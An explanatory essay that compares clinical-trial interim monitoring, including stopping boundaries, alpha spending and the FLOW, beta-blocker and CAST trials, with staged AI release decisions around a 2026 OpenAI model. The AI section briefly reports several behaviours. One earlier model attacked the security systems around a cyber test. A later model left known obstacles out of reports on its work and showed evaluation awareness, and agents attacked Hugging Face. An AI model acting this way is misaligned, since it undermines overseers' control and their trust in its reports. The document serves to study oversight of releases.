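# Clinical trial interim analysis and data monitoring committees as models for AI release decisions

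## How a drug trial and an AI release are decided

A randomised clinical trial assigns patients by chance to either the treatment being tested or an alternative. Large trials run for years, and many include at least one interim analysis, which compares the two groups before the trial's planned end. The people running the trial normally do not see these comparisons. A data monitoring committee, a small group of independent experts, reviews them in confidence and advises whether the trial should continue, under rules that the trial's designers wrote before the first interim analysis.

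Companies that build large AI models also decide on releases in steps. They test a model while they are still training it, let their own staff use it, open it to a few outside customers and then sell it widely. At each step someone reads the results and decides whether to go on or hold back. People who run drug trials have made such decisions under written rules for about fifty years, and the question is how much of their practice AI developers could adopt.

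### One trial from start to finish

The FLOW trial tested whether semaglutide, the diabetes drug sold as Ozempic, protects the kidneys of people with both type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The drug maker Novo Nordisk was the sponsor, meaning it ran and paid for the trial.

A trial starts with a protocol, which fixes what the investigators will measure and how they will analyse it. *Glucagon‐like peptide‐1 receptor agonists and kidney outcomes* describes the primary outcome of the FLOW trial as the time until a patient's kidneys failed or permanently lost at least half of their filtering capacity, or the patient died of kidney failure or cardiovascular disease. The US drug regulator, the FDA, in its edition of the international guideline on trial statistics (ICH E9), treats redefining the primary outcome after anyone has seen results by group as almost always unacceptable.

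Investigators, the doctors who treat and follow the patients, enrolled people from June 2019 to May 2021, according to *Effect of semaglutide on COVID-19 and other infections*. Random assignment put 1,767 of them in the treatment arm, which received a weekly semaglutide injection, and 1,766 in the control arm, which received a matching placebo, according to the *CVOT summit report 2024*. Everyone kept taking their usual kidney medicines. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the arms comes from either the drug or chance.

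The statistical test deals with the second possibility. It assumes the null hypothesis, that semaglutide makes no difference, and gives the probability that chance would then produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is small enough, the sponsor rejects the null hypothesis and claims an effect. Claiming an effect that doesn't exist is a type I error, and missing a real one is a type II error. By the conventions in the FDA's guideline, designers limit the probability of a type I error to 5% or less and that of a type II error to between 10% and 20%. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error, so a trial with 90% power will detect an effect of the stated size nine times in ten.

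Both numbers describe how a procedure performs over many uses. Nobody can tell from FLOW alone whether its result was a fluke, because the trial's design determines only how often trials built the same way would give misleading results.

The length of the FLOW trial depended on the number of primary outcomes, not a fixed end date, because a patient whose kidneys stay stable adds little to the comparison. *Kidney and Survival Outcomes with Semaglutide by CKD Severity* reports that after an interim analysis, the data monitoring committee recommended stopping at 570 events because of overwhelming benefit. Novo Nordisk announced on 10 October 2023 that it would stop the trial, and in March 2024 it announced a 24% reduction in the primary outcome.

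### Why anyone looks early, and who gets to look

Waiting to end a trial can hurt people, both when the drug is harmful and when it works. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a trial of atabecestat, a drug for the earliest stage of Alzheimer's disease, that was stopped because the drug was causing serious rises in liver enzymes. By then, 557 of a planned 1,650 participants had joined. The drug also turned out to worsen cognition. When a drug works, every extra month leaves the control arm without it. In FLOW, the control arm was half of 3,533 seriously ill people.

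Checking results during a trial also carries risks. Each additional test is another chance for a false positive, so applying a 5% threshold at every look raises the overall false-positive rate above 5%. And a doctor who hears that the new drug is ahead may start enrolling different patients or judging outcomes more favorably. Under the FDA's guideline, investigators therefore learn only whether the trial will continue, stop or change its procedures.

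Blinding guards against the same bias. In the double-blind FLOW trial, neither the patients nor the investigators and sponsor staff involved in their care knew who was getting semaglutide.

The monitoring committee usually sees unblinded results. It is generally the only group that can see both safety and efficacy results by arm while a trial is running, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*. The FDA's draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is non-binding, and its advice is based on the fact that a committee that sees side effects without benefits cannot weigh one against the other. There are exceptions, such as the trial in transplant patients described in *Design and Rationale of Cytokine Filtration in Lung Transplantation (GLUSorb)*, where the board assesses safety blind but may ask for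 the treatment codes if something worries it.

A trial can keep its interim results confidential even when patients and investigators know who received the drug. TWIST, a stroke trial, is open in this way, but *Statistical analysis plan for the randomized controlled trial* specifies that only the committee receives interim results, through a statistician with no other role in the trial. RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, was also open. On several occasions the UK medicines regulator asked RECOVERY's committee either to suspend recruitment or to hand over data on deaths in each treatment group. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* explains why the committee kept to the principle of not disclosing such data.

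A committee with this much information has little formal power. It recommends, and the sponsor decides.

### One AI model from training to general release

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Testers can examine a checkpoint while training continues from it, so the company may release a different version from the one they tested.

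GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example because the company published an unusual amount about the steps leading to its release. Astra was trained in OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The closest equivalent to a trial protocol was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on severe risks. Its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model at that level needs extra safeguards during development as well as before release.

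OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) together let readers identify when the company looked at evidence and made a decision.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI had in front of it | What it decided | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a break-in in July | Its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test (Astra had no part in this) | Pause certain frontier training, some of it Astra's, for two weeks | OpenAI |
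| 7 August | Signs that Astra might be Critical | Slow development and hold the release until safeguards were ready | Axios |
| 28 August | New security requirements in place for training | Restart a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | OpenAI |
| 1 September | Benchmarks, and expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Designate Astra as Critical and judge its safeguards sufficient for release | OpenAI |
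| 3 September | The finished safety tests | Open Astra to a limited set of organisations | Axios |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a separate "blocking" alignment evaluation that had to be run before staff could use the model. It tests whether the model stays within its instructions and restrictions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users were to get access within days of the first organisations. Advanced cybersecurity work stayed limited to a small group of testers. After release, OpenAI runs automatic monitors on Astra's activity that can halt a task.

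Other releases follow the same broad pattern. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity experts, planned to add trusted partners, and then opened it to top-tier subscribers and paying developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Sometimes an outside party decides who gets access. When OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, its chief executive reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

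Conditions for stopping are common too, at least on paper. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

FLOW counted kidney failures and deaths, while most of Astra's tests measured a stand-in for harm, which trial statisticians call a surrogate. For example, OpenAI planted tempting targets around a cyber test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the surrogate, but the FDA's guideline warns that treatments with highly positive surrogate results have often gone on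 to harm patients.

The other difference is blinding. Nobody at an AI developer is blinded to the results, and the model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness (behaviour suggesting that the model recognizes a situation as a test) in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A patient guessing which treatment they were receiving would cause a milder version of the same problem.

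### Two ways to get a release wrong

A developer can clear a model for the next stage even though it fails the stated standard, which is a false approval, or hold back a model that meets the standard.

Matching these to a trial's errors requires choosing a null hypothesis. If it is "this model fails the standard", the evidence has to overturn a presumption against release. A false approval is then a type I error, whose probability the design caps, and power is the chance that an acceptable model is approved. If the null hypothesis is instead "this model is fine", the cap protects the developer, and a small, careless test will rarely find a reason to block release. Similarly, the FDA's guideline for drug trials does not accept a failure to find a difference between two drugs as showing that they are equivalent. This matters for results like Astra's zero, because a system that misbehaves 3%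 of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing 100 independent tests without a failure.

Either error is harmful. Wrongly approving a Critical model could give attackers new tools. Holding a model back unnecessarily denies people something useful, and in cybersecurity those people include defenders trying to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI acknowledged a smaller version of this second harm in *Path to Astra*, warning that extra safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

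It can be hard to tell whether a given decision was an error. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.2 was therefore worse than GPT-6, the previous model on sale, in roughly the area where OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1.

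Whether that was a false approval depends on the standard for release. OpenAI states its standard in words, requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before the September launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no passing score with these figures. The results show that Astra did better than Sol, but not whether 91.5% was good enough.

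### Where the comparison could fail

A clearer standard would help, but the trial model could still fail in two places, the first of which is the statistics. FLOW could combine its results into one answer because the drug was the same in 2023 as in 2019. An AI developer that gets a bad result usually wants to retrain the model, and the tests from before and after retraining then measure different systems. How much of the error guarantee still holds after retraining is a mathematical question.

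The second problem is institutional. Novo Nordisk paid for FLOW, but the advice to stop came from people outside the company who had seen the results by arm. OpenAI trained Astra, organised its testing, read the results and chose the release date. Setting up an equivalent committee for such a company would mean finding suitable people and writing contracts that define their access and authority. Solving either problem would not solve the other. A developer could freeze a model, apply a flawless stopping rule and then ignore the result, while an independent committee with full powers could still have no valid error rate to work with if the model changed every fortnight.

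## Setting a stopping boundary for repeated looks

A stopping boundary lets a committee look at a trial several times without raising the false-positive rate above 5%. It has one value for each look, and the gap between the two arms must reach that value before the committee recommends stopping. Statisticians choose the values so that a useless drug would reach at least one of them in only 5% of trials.

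Statisticians compare looks at different amounts of data by converting the difference between the arms into a z-score. The z-score is that difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference with that much data. If the drug has no effect, z follows a bell curve centred on zero and has a 5% chance of falling above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The worked example in this section is a trial with five equally spaced looks and a two-sided 5% test, which allows 2.5% for false claims of benefit and 2.5% for false claims of harm. Many published tables use a one-sided 2.5% test, which counts only false claims of benefit. The z values are the same to two decimal places, so readers can use either kind of table as long as they don't confuse 2.5% with 5%.

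### Why 5% at each look becomes 14%

In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often an ineffective drug passes a 5% significance test at least once when researchers repeat it as data accumulate. *Interim Monitoring*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, lists these rates for equally spaced looks alongside the rates for tests that share no data.

| Number of looks | False positives, same trial | False positives, unrelated tests |
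| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The rate keeps climbing for as long as anyone keeps looking. With unlimited looks, a useless drug is certain to pass eventually.

The figures for a single trial are lower because its looks share data. If 1,000 trials of useless drugs each have one look halfway and one at the end, about 50 cross 1.96 at the halfway look. About 50 also cross at the end, but 17 of those had already crossed at the first look, because the halfway data make up half of the final data. That leaves 33 new false positives and a total of 83. If the two tests used different patients, only two or three trials in 1,000 would cross both times, and the total would be about 98.

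The information fraction t is the share of the planned patients or events that the trial has collected by a given look. The z-scores at an earlier look s and a later look t have a correlation of √(s/t), which reflects how much their data overlap. The z-scores at the halfway and final looks therefore have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71. For looks after 10 and 10,000 patients, the correlation is only 0.03, so they inflate the false-positive rate almost as much as two separate experiments would.

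One way to correct for repeated looks is to require a lower p-value at each one. McPherson calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The next question is whether every look should have the same threshold.

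### Three boundaries for five looks

To calculate any of these boundaries, divide the trial into five equal blocks of patients. If the drug does nothing, each block produces its own independent z-score, centred on zero. The z-score at look k combines the blocks so far:

Z(k) = (block 1 + … + block k) / √k

A computer can then find the proportion of useless-drug trials that cross the boundary at look 1, remove those trials, add the next block to the rest, find the proportion of all the original trials that cross at look 2, and so on. With a cutoff of 1.96 at all five looks, the proportions are 5.0%, 3.3%, 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.6%, which add up to 14.2%. Designing a boundary means raising the cutoffs until the sum is 5%.

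The Haybittle-Peto boundary avoids most of this work. In 1971, Haybittle proposed requiring a z of 3 at interim looks and keeping the usual 1.96 for the final test. A later version adjusts both thresholds to keep the total chance of a false positive within 5%. The four interim looks each use a p-value threshold of 0.001 (z of 3.29), together adding at most 0.4%, and the final look uses the remaining 4.6% (z of 2.00). The chance of at least one false positive can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the 5% limit holds however the looks overlap and whenever they happen.

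Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the final analysis. Suppose z is 3.1 at the fourth look, just short of 3.29, so the trial continues. In the last fifth of the trial, patients on the drug do clearly worse than patients on placebo, and the final z is 2.05. The trial now counts as a success, although the evidence for the drug was stronger at the fourth look, when the committee declined to stop.

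Pocock's 1977 boundary uses the same cutoff at every look. Raising the cutoff until the five contributions add up to 5% gives 2.41, equivalent to a p-value of 0.0158 at each look. The cutoff rises with the number of looks, from 2.18 for two to 2.56 for ten.

O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 a boundary that starts very high and falls. It is easiest to understand on a different scale. Multiply each z by √t and the result behaves like a running total, to which each block of patients adds its own independent amount. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is a constant on this scale. With five looks, the running total must reach 2.04 at some point, whether after one block or five. Converting back to z gives 2.04 × √(5/k):

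| Look | Share of data | Haybittle-Peto | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | O'Brien-Fleming as a p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 3.29 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.29 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 3.29 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.29 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Using the running total also avoids the problem with Haybittle-Peto, because a trial whose total is below 2.04 at the fourth look can reach 2.04 at the fifth only if the last block of patients favours the drug. According to the University of Washington lecture, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is the steepest falling boundary with this property.

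### What each boundary favours

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis. A final z of 2.2 would be a clear success in a trial with no interim looks, but it falls short of Pocock's boundary. The trial therefore needs more patients to keep its power. In the University of Washington lecture's example, a trial with 90% power needs 165 patients per arm with no interim looks, 168 with four looks and an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary, and 195 with four looks and a Pocock-type boundary. According to the lecture, Pocock himself recommends against his procedure.

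Those are maximum sizes, which a trial that stops early doesn't reach. The University of Wisconsin's *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), a software manual, has worked examples of how often trials stop early when the drug is as good as the designers hoped. With an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary and 90% power, almost no trial stops at the first of five looks. About 10% have stopped by the second look, 45% by the third and 75% by the fourth. In a Pocock-type example, 23% stop at the first look and 49% have stopped by the second. That example uses a one-sided 5% test, which has lower cutoffs, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

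The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is strict at early looks and close to an ordinary test at the last one. Early strictness is useful because staff may still be learning the protocol, the first patients may differ from later ones, and a handful of events can produce a large z. The boundary also suits trials where long-term effects matter, because such a trial will rarely stop before it has long-term data. However, a drug with a substantial early benefit may have to wait, since stopping at the first look requires a result that chance would produce about five times in a million.

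Haybittle-Peto is the simplest boundary to apply, and it's valid for any test statistic. A committee that expects to stop only for a dramatic result loses little by using it.

### Budgeting the error instead of the looks

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming calculations both assume equally spaced looks, with the number set in advance. Real trials are hard to fit to that schedule because committees meet when their members are free and recruitment speeds up and slows down. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed the need for a fixed schedule. The designers choose an alpha spending function, which specifies how much of the total 5% the trial may have used by each information fraction. The function starts at zero, never falls, and reaches the full 5% when the information fraction is 1. The committee can then look at any time, and the function determines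 the cutoff.

Lan and DeMets gave one function that comes close to O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and one that comes close to Pocock's:

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. The cutoff z has an area of α/2 to its right under the same curve.

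Lan and DeMets wrote their formulas for a one-sided test and halved α for a two-sided one. A two-sided 5% test therefore uses an α of 2.5%, which makes z 2.2414 in the O'Brien-Fleming-type formula. The result is the amount for one side, and doubling it gives the total. Someone who mistakenly puts 5% straight into that formula gets a z of 1.96 and has spent 0.19% by the second look instead of 0.08%. That is still a legitimate way to spend 5%, but its early cutoffs are lower than O'Brien and Fleming's. The Pocock-type formula gives the same total either way because it is proportional to α.

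| Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming type: total alpha spent | Cutoff for z | Pocock type: total alpha spent | Cutoff for z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.0001% | 4.88 | 1.48% | 2.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.08% | 3.36 | 2.62% | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.76% | 2.68 | 3.54% | 2.41 |
| 0.8 | 2.44% | 2.29 | 4.32% | 2.40 |
| 1.0 | 5.00% | 2.03 | 5.00% | 2.39 |

The software calculates the cutoffs one look at a time. At the first look, the O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows a 0.0001% chance of a false positive, which sets the cutoff at z = 4.88. At the second look, the total allowance rises to 0.08%. The software sets the second cutoff at 3.36, so that a drug with no effect has exactly a 0.08% chance of crossing the cutoff at either look. Each cutoff depends only on the looks so far, not on the number or dates of future looks.

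Lan and DeMets considered very high early cutoffs unnecessarily strict and suggested capping them at 3.5. In their one-sided 5% example, the cap lowers the first cutoff from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91, and leaves the later ones unchanged.

### An extra look nobody planned

Suppose the trial uses the O'Brien-Fleming-type function and has passed its fourth look without stopping. The regulator asks for a safety review, and the committee will see the efficacy results again at 90% of the information. Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original tables don't cover this case, because they assumed five looks and the trial now has six.

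The spending function handles it in three steps.

1. At t = 0.9 the total allowance is 3.63%. The first four looks used 2.44%, so the extra look may use 1.19%.
2. The software looks for the cutoff that a useless drug would cross for the first time at this look in 1.19% of trials. It is about 2.19.
3. The final look gets what remains, 1.37%. Its cutoff rises from 2.03 to about 2.08.

The first four cutoffs stay as they were, so the committee doesn't have to reconsider any earlier decision. The extra look raises the final cutoff, so a final z of 2.05, which would have been a success under the original plan, is now a failure. If the committee kept the old final cutoff of 2.03, the overall false-positive rate would be about 5.3%.

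The extra look in that example has an outside reason. A committee could also schedule one because the last result came close to the boundary, which would violate the mathematical assumption that the timing of looks is independent of the results. DeMets and Lan (1994) discuss the size of the effect in *Interim Analysis*. Their earlier work found that the overall error changed very little with the two common functions, even when a committee more than doubled the frequency of its looks after a strong trend. Proschan and colleagues studied the worst case and found that someone trying hard to abuse a spending function could double the error rate. With the functions that trials commonly use, however, deliberate timing raised the error rate no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

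### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

Lan and DeMets developed spending functions because of the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored. In the trial, 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack received either the heart drug propranolol or a placebo. The main outcome was death from any cause. Enrollment began in 1978, and the monitoring board planned to review the data seven times before the scheduled end in June 1982.

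Friedman, DeMets and Hardy explain in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* that the board considered Pocock's and Peto's boundaries but chose O'Brien and Fleming's because it protected against misleading early results and its final cutoff was close enough to 1.96 that the trial didn't need more patients. The table lists the deaths and z-scores from the University of Wisconsin manual beside the O'Brien-Fleming cutoffs for seven equally spaced looks.

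| Review | Deaths so far | z | Cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1979 | 56 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| October 1979 | 77 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| March 1980 | 126 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| October 1980 | 177 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| April 1981 | 247 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| October 1981 | 318 | 2.82 | 2.23 |
| June 1982 (planned) | | | 2.06 |

Under a plain 5% rule, the board would have stopped the trial in October 1979, based on 77 deaths. The z-score then stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 for a year and a half. By April 1981 it was just short of the cutoff, and a Norwegian trial had just reported fewer deaths among patients taking a similar drug, timolol. The board still recommended continuing because the members didn't find their own data convincing yet. They also had no evidence that starting a beta-blocker more than six months after a heart attack helped, so they saw no ethical problem in leaving the placebo group untreated.

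In October 1981 z reached 2.82 against a cutoff of 2.23, and the board voted narrowly to stop. One argument for continuing was that patients would take the drug for years, and few had been in the trial for four. One argument for stopping was that patients had been promised in the consent form that the study would end as soon as propranolol proved beneficial. The institute accepted the recommendation, and the trial ended nine months early. After an average of 25 months, 7.2% of the propranolol group had died, compared with 9.8% of the placebo group.

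The boundary informed that decision but did not determine it. DeMets and Lan describe crossings as guidelines, and a board may continue the trial after one. Continuing can only lower the chance of a false positive, because the trial passes up an opportunity to claim success. They suggest that a board that continues should reclaim the alpha spent at earlier looks and use it for later ones.

Critics later pointed out that the trial hadn't met the conditions its stopping boundary assumed. The seven-look table requires the same number of deaths between reviews, but the board scheduled its meetings by date, and the number of new deaths between reviews ranged from 21 to 71. Simulations by DeMets and Gail suggested that uneven spacing usually has little effect on the O'Brien-Fleming boundary's error rate. But nobody could say what the cutoff would have been if the board had met between April and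 October 1981, or again in November.

The uncertain total number of deaths was harder to deal with. The designers expected 628 deaths by June 1982, but the death rate in the placebo group was lower than they had assumed, and a later estimate put the total at around 400. The 318 deaths recorded by the October 1981 review were therefore 51% or 80% of the trial's planned information, depending on which total is used. The seven-look plan treated that review as 86%.

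With an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, whether the trial crosses the boundary depends on the expected total number of deaths. If that total is 628, the function allows a cumulative type I error of only 0.33% by that look, so even a trial with no previous looks would need a z of 2.94, above the observed 2.82. If the total is 400, the function allows 2.4%, the cutoff is between 2.26 and 2.43, and 2.82 crosses it comfortably. The choice of function also matters. The Wisconsin manual's reworking spends alpha at a constant rate, which gives a cutoff of 2.54 at that look even with 628 expected deaths. Propranolol's benefit was consistent with the timolol trial, so there is little reason to think the board made the wrong decision. But a spending function still requires a good estimate of the total.

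### What the method assumes

The guarantee of 5% depends on conditions that a well-run drug trial usually meets, or nearly meets.

1. The treatment stays the same, as semaglutide did throughout FLOW. If a company changed the drug's formula halfway through, the combined z would describe a mixture of two drugs. The 5% would then limit only the chance of claiming an effect when neither version works, and a success would not show which version had worked. Retraining an AI model between tests creates the same difficulty.

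2. The trial tests one hypothesis. DeMets and Lan require a clearly stated primary question before any monitoring begins. The 5% covers that question alone. In one of their examples, a drug crosses the boundary for delaying the onset of AIDS while deaths move in the wrong direction. The boundary gives no guidance there, and they think it may be prudent to continue the trial. Testing ten outcomes with ten separate boundaries would bring back the problem of multiple chances.

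3. The maximum amount of information is known, at least approximately. The information fraction needs a denominator, and the heart attack trial had two candidates. Trials that count patients have an easier time, because the target is in the protocol. Trials that count deaths or other events have to forecast them.

4. The plan exists before the first look. Lan and DeMets say that the choice of spending function has to come before anyone monitors the data. Suppose a sponsor sees a z of 2.45 at the first of five looks and only then picks a function. With the Pocock type, the cutoff is 2.44 and the trial is a success. With the O'Brien-Fleming type, the cutoff is 4.88 and the result is nowhere near. Anyone free to choose afterwards can turn many ordinary fluctuations into findings. The number and timing of looks can change later under a spending function, although the University of Washington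 lecture still advises planning them.

5. The z-scores behave as the theory predicts. Stata's *Introduction to group sequential designs*, a software manual, states the condition precisely: the scores from successive looks must jointly follow a normal distribution, with correlations that depend only on how much data each look includes. Tests of averages, proportions and survival times all come close in large samples. Small samples don't. With five patients per arm at the first look, the usual test statistic has fatter tails than the bell curve, so comparing it directly with a z cutoff produces too many false positives. The Washington lecture recommends calculating a p-value from the correct small-sample distribution and comparing that with the boundary's p-value instead. For five looks with Pocock's boundary, the two-sided p-value to beat is 0.0158, however few patients the trial has.

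## Stopping for harm or futility, and what an early stop does to the estimate

Committees usually stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would need to stop it for benefit. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) includes a case history of the Coronary Drug Project, which tested several heart drugs from 1966 to 1974. In the first 30 months, the z-score for clofibrate passed the conventional cutoff of 1.96 in the drug's favour three times, but the committee let the trial continue. By the end, 25.5% of the clofibrate group and 25.4% of the placebo group had died. In 1971 the same committee stopped another drug, dextrothyroxine, because more patients were dying on it, although the z-score was 1.88, below the cutoff.

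A claim of benefit changes how doctors treat patients for years, so it has to be right and convincing. Dropping a drug that looks harmful requires only enough evidence that giving it to more people would be wrong, because gathering further proof would expose patients in the trial to more possible harm.

To build this into a design, statisticians treat benefit and harm as two one-sided tests, each with its own alpha and spending function, such as the O'Brien-Fleming type for benefit and the Pocock type for harm. With five looks and an alpha of 2.5% on each side, stopping at the first look then requires a z above 4.88 for benefit but only one below −2.44 for harm. If a drug is as good as the designers of a 90%-power trial hoped, the trial would cross that harm boundary at the first look about once in 20,000 trials. Designers can also give the harm side more than 2.5%, because crossing the harm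 boundary never leads to a claim that the drug works.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Weak evidence of harm is less useful when doctors already believe in the drug. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors assumed that they also prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to either the drug that had suppressed them or a placebo.

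DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, report that the board met in March 1987, three months before enrollment began. The investigators had planned a one-sided 5% test for benefit, and the board tightened it to 2.5%. The board also added a boundary for harm, symmetric with the one for benefit, but made it advisory so that members could use their own judgement about negative results.

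In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the arms labelled only Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y. Members could not tell whether the drugs were causing deaths or preventing them. The 22 deaths were about 5% of the number expected by the end, so the board judged them too few to act on. It stayed blinded and planned to meet again in six months.

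Drug Y was the active treatment. Nineteen deaths against three gives a z of roughly 3.4, and DeMets and Friedman report that this result would have crossed the harm boundary. But the clinics had not yet reported every death. The full count at that date was 22 against 10, which gives a z of roughly 2.1 and would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have made the right decision on incomplete data, and the evidence would have weakened as the missing reports arrived.

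The trial's coordinating centre kept checking the numbers every month and warned the sponsor in January 1989 that the gap was growing. The board unblinded itself in a conference call on 2 March, then asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths. In mid-April it found that the combined results for the three drugs had crossed the harm boundary, and it recommended dropping encainide and flecainide. By then, the trial had recorded only 15% of its expected events. The April figures below come from the *Preliminary report* (1989) and the others from DeMets and Friedman.

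| When | What the figures count | Active drug | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1988 | Sudden deaths reported so far, all three drugs | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 |
| September 1988, with late reports | Sudden deaths, all three drugs | 22 | 10 |
| April 1989 | Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, encainide and flecainide | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 |
| April 1989 | Deaths from any cause, encainide and flecainide | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 |
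| Final count | All deaths and cardiac arrests, encainide and flecainide | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats in these patients, but the death rate was about two and a half times as high. If the board had scheduled its first look at 25% or 50% of the expected deaths, more patients would have died before anyone noticed. Stopping too early could also have done harm. DeMets and Friedman point out that doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs if the data had not been convincing, putting even more patients at risk.

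Moricizine continued in a redesigned trial that had an asymmetric harm boundary and added a placebo to the first two weeks, when patients were trying the drug out. By April 1991 that phase had 12 sudden deaths in one arm and 3 in the other. The board unblinded itself and learned that the 12 were on moricizine, but the difference had not crossed the boundary, so it let the trial continue. In July the count was 15 to 3 and the main comparison had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit, and the board recommended stopping.

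### Conditional power

That 10% figure is a conditional power, the probability of a positive final result given the data so far and an assumption about the data to come. The Coronary Drug Project's committee used a rough version in 1973 for low-dose oestrogen, when 19.9% of the treated patients and 18.8% of the placebo group had died. For oestrogen to finish significantly ahead, deaths in the remaining period would have had to be as low as 1.5% among the surviving treated patients, against 6.4% among the surviving placebo patients. The committee stopped the treatment partly because it thought this extremely unlikely.

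The general formula is in a tutorial by Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*. For a one-sided 2.5% test:

Conditional power = Φ( (b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

Here t is the information fraction and b is z√t, the running total from the O'Brien-Fleming calculation. The drift θ is the average final z under the assumed treatment effect. For an effect the trial has 90% power to detect, θ is 3.24.

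Suppose z is 0.5 at half the planned information. The running total is 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.354. The second half of the trial will add 0.5θ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The final total has to reach 1.96.

| Assumption about the remaining data | θ | Expected final z | Conditional power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The current trend continues (θ = b/t) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4% |
| The drug works as well as the designers hoped | 3.24 | 1.97 | 51% |

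A committee that stops when conditional power falls below 20% would end this trial under the first assumption and continue it under the second. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found 11 trials that stopped for futility and reported a conditional power, but only two of them stated which assumption they had used.

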